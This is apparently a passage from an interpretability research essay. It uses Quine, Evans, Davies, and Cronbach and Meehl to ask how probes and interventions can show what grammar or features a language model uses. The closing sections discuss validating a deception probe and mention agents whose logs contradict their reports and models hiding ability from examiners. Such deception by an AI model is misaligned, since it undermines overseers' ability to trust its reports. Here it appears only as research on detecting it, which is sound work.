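Each grammar produces the same $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ sentences, such as "dogs chase cats". Grammar 1 builds that sentence from "dogs" and "chase cats", and Grammar 2 builds it from "dogs chase" and "cats". Speakers' judgements of which sentences are acceptable can't favour either grammar, because both grammars allow all eight. Quine considers asking speakers directly whether "chase cats" is a real unit. He objects that this is circular, because linguists don't understand the question themselves until they can explain what would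 make something a real unit.

Quine allows that we could choose between the grammars if speakers accept some transformations of a sentence and not others. In "Dogs chase cats, and so do foxes", "do" stands for "chase cats". English has no similar word for "dogs chase". This is some evidence for Grammar 1, but it comes from outside the original eight sentences.

Researchers can look for the same kind of evidence in a model. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, collected sentence structures that have identical dependency trees but differ under Chomsky's Minimalism, a theory based on phrases. Kennedy applied Hewitt and Manning's structural probe to them and reports that BERT's activations capture this deeper hierarchy. The test is clever because the two kinds of theory predict different results. However, if the sentences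 also differ in meaning, the probe might be responding to that instead.

Other domains also depend on theory. Biologists inferred the evolutionary tree that Goodfire used, and AlphaFold predicted most of the protein shapes that Setlur and colleagues used. Biologists have more ways to test their theories independently, though, since they can run experiments on the protein itself. Chess is the exception, because its rules settle every position without any theory.

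### Causal structure as an answer to Quine

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed an account of what makes one of two equivalent theories correct. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences such as "John is bald". Two theories of this language both give the right meaning for every sentence. One lists the meaning of each sentence separately, in 100 rules. The other has a rule for each name, a rule for each predicate and one rule for combining them, 21 in all.

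Evans thought the two theories could still differ in whether they are true of a particular speaker. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, explains that, on this view, a good theory has to reflect the causal structure of the states, presumably in the brain, that underlie a speaker's understanding of sentences. Suppose that after an injury someone can no longer understand any of the ten sentences about John but still understands the other 90. That would suggest that a single state was responsible for "John" in all ten, as the 21-rule theory implies. If the speaker had learned 100 separate facts, we would have no reason to expect them to lose those ten together.

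Martin Davies developed this into conditions for tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge of a rule that guides behaviour without being written down anywhere in the system. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies his conditions to language models:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs mean something.
- Causal systematicity: when several inputs share a pattern of meaning, one component is responsible for the right output in all of them.
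- Syntactic structure: those inputs have some property in common that brings this component into play.

Suppose a network answers "Paris" to many different sentences about the Eiffel Tower. It may have memorised each sentence, or it may process them all through one component, which Davies calls a causal common factor. The answers would be the same either way, but changing a common factor should change all of them, whereas changing one memorised sentence should affect only the answer to that sentence. Budding regards this as a reply to Quine, because an intervention can distinguish two systems that behave identically.

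Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations would fail the condition on syntactic structure. The activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so sentences about coffee may have no exact pattern in common. Budding proposes a weaker condition, which requires only that inputs with similar meanings have nearby vectors. Language models meet this condition because they place similar words close together.

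Budding relies on the ROME edits by Meng and colleagues as evidence for causal systematicity. An edit to one fact usually carried over to rewordings of that fact and mostly left other facts unchanged, as expected if the edit changed a common factor. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over, common factors may extend over several layers, and Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not identify the best layer to edit.

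A ROME edit can also override information from elsewhere in the model, so it might carry over to every rewording even if the model had originally found the answer in several different ways. Damaging a component would be a better test, because it is closer to the injury in Evans's example. If the model could then no longer answer "Ankara" under any wording but still got other facts right, it must have been using something common to all the wordings. *KnowledgeDebugger* traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to different layers for different wordings, which is weak evidence against a single common factor.

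Evans and Davies explain clearly what it would mean for one grammar to be true of a model and an equivalent one false. The question is then about the model's mechanism, and researchers face the same difficulties as they do with any mechanism. They can use interventions to distinguish memorised sentences from shared rules fairly easily, because damage to the model would have very different effects in each case. Grammar 1 and Grammar 2 are harder to tell apart, since both use shared parts. A researcher could look for an activation that represents "chase cats" as a unit and swap it into another sentence. But several explanations of the same XOR network passed tests of this kind, and so did a "carry" that Llama-3.1-8B apparently doesn't use.

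The word "represent" is also ambiguous. In *Linguistic representations in large language models*, Buder-Gröndahl points out that the claim that models represent linguistic structures is trivially true on some readings and trivially false on others. Very little could count against the claim if it means only that a probe can recover a tree from the activations. If it means that the model stores a labelled drawing of the tree, nobody should expect to find one. Buder-Gröndahl finds it surprisingly difficult to state an informative claim between these two, and connects this difficulty to old disputes about whether people represent grammar. Davies's conditions are one candidate, since they would count a parse tree as part of the mechanism only if the model used the same components to process sentences with the same structure.

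### Measurement without a gold standard

All three arguments matter only if premise 3 is true and external ground truth provides something other tests cannot. Psychologists faced this question long before interpretability researchers did. They measure anxiety even though no record outside psychology shows how anxious a person is. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how psychologists could justify such a test.

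Psychologists call a quality such as anxiety a construct. To validate a test of it, they state how the construct should relate to other constructs and to things they can observe. Cronbach and Meehl call these linked claims a nomological network. A theory of anxiety might imply that anxious people perform worse under threat, that patients with anxiety disorders score higher than other people, and that scores fall after successful treatment. None of these facts is a gold standard, but test results that fit all of them give psychologists some reason to trust the test, especially if rival explanations would have predicted something else.

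A failed prediction is harder to interpret. According to Cronbach and Meehl, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may be faulty. Probing research has the same difficulty. When Agarwal and colleagues found that better parse trees weren't associated with better grammar, the probes could have been faulty, the assumption that models use such trees could have been wrong, or the comparison could have been too small to detect the link. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) describes a way to reduce this uncertainty. The researchers trained language models on text generated from a very large probabilistic grammar derived from natural language, so they knew for certain which grammar had produced every sentence. Quine's problem remains, because a model could learn to predict these sentences using a different grammar.

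Agreement between judges can also be hard to interpret. Quine discusses questionnaires that the philosopher Arne Næss used to ask ordinary people which expressions were synonymous. He notes that even highly uniform answers could show either that people recognise the same relation between meanings or only that they use the word "synonymous" in the same way. High agreement about which sentences are "sarcastic" would be ambiguous in the same way.

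An experiment in Geneva avoided the problem by not using the word "analytic". People were given several untitled lists of sentences, one of which contained only sentences that are true by virtue of their meaning, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", and were asked to sort new sentences into the lists. Quine reports that the results were indecisive at best, but the method suits SAE features rather well. A researcher could show people sentences that activate a feature, without any label, and ask them to pick out new sentences that also activate it. If they succeed, the feature tracks something people can recognise, whether or not a label such as "sarcasm" describes it correctly.

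It is equally important that a measure stays low when the property it measures is absent. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested syntax probes with invented words and found that the probes depended partly on meaning. They argue that earlier probing studies could not support the claim that BERT encodes syntax, because none had rigorously separated syntax from meaning. A deception probe would need many such tests. It should give low scores to honest mistakes, novels, and accurate reports of someone else's lie. A probe that had only learned to detect the topic of lying would wrongly give those reports high scores.

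### What interventions can replace

Interpretability researchers can come close to changing one part of a model while leaving the rest alone, which psychologists can rarely do with a mind. This gives them an advantage that Cronbach and Meehl didn't have. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations. The model became worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is strong evidence that it uses this information. The survey also recommends that researchers define exactly what they are testing and use new material, so that a model can't succeed by relying on familiar examples.

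Such an experiment is persuasive partly because its outcome is easy to recognise. Anyone who knows English can see that "the keys is" is wrong. The same is true of experiments on a direction that controls refusals, since a reader can tell whether a model has refused. In these cases, prediction and intervention can largely replace an external label for the feature.

Deception is different because the outcome is hard to label. Suppose researchers remove a supposed deception direction and a model stops making a certain false statement. They may have removed an intention to deceive, changed what the model believes, or made it treat the scene as real instead of fictional. The intervention gives them more evidence, but to decide between these explanations they would still need to answer the questions that made the original examples hard to label.

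Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a general rule but roughly right about deception. Researchers need some cases with known answers to show that a method works, but they don't need an external label for every finding. The further a new finding is from those cases, the less the method's success on them supports it. The parasite features in the addition example are a good reason to require cases with known answers.

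Cronbach and Meehl were fairly hopeful that a measure could become more trusted than the standard first used to validate it. The first successful intelligence tests were accepted because they agreed with teachers' judgements of their pupils. Later, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that she was stupid, psychologists would look for what had distorted the teachers' judgement before rejecting the test. A deception detector might develop in the same way, starting with agents whose logs contradict their reports and whose written reasoning states an intention to mislead. Intelligence tests had an advantage, though, because the children were not trying to hide their ability from the examiner.
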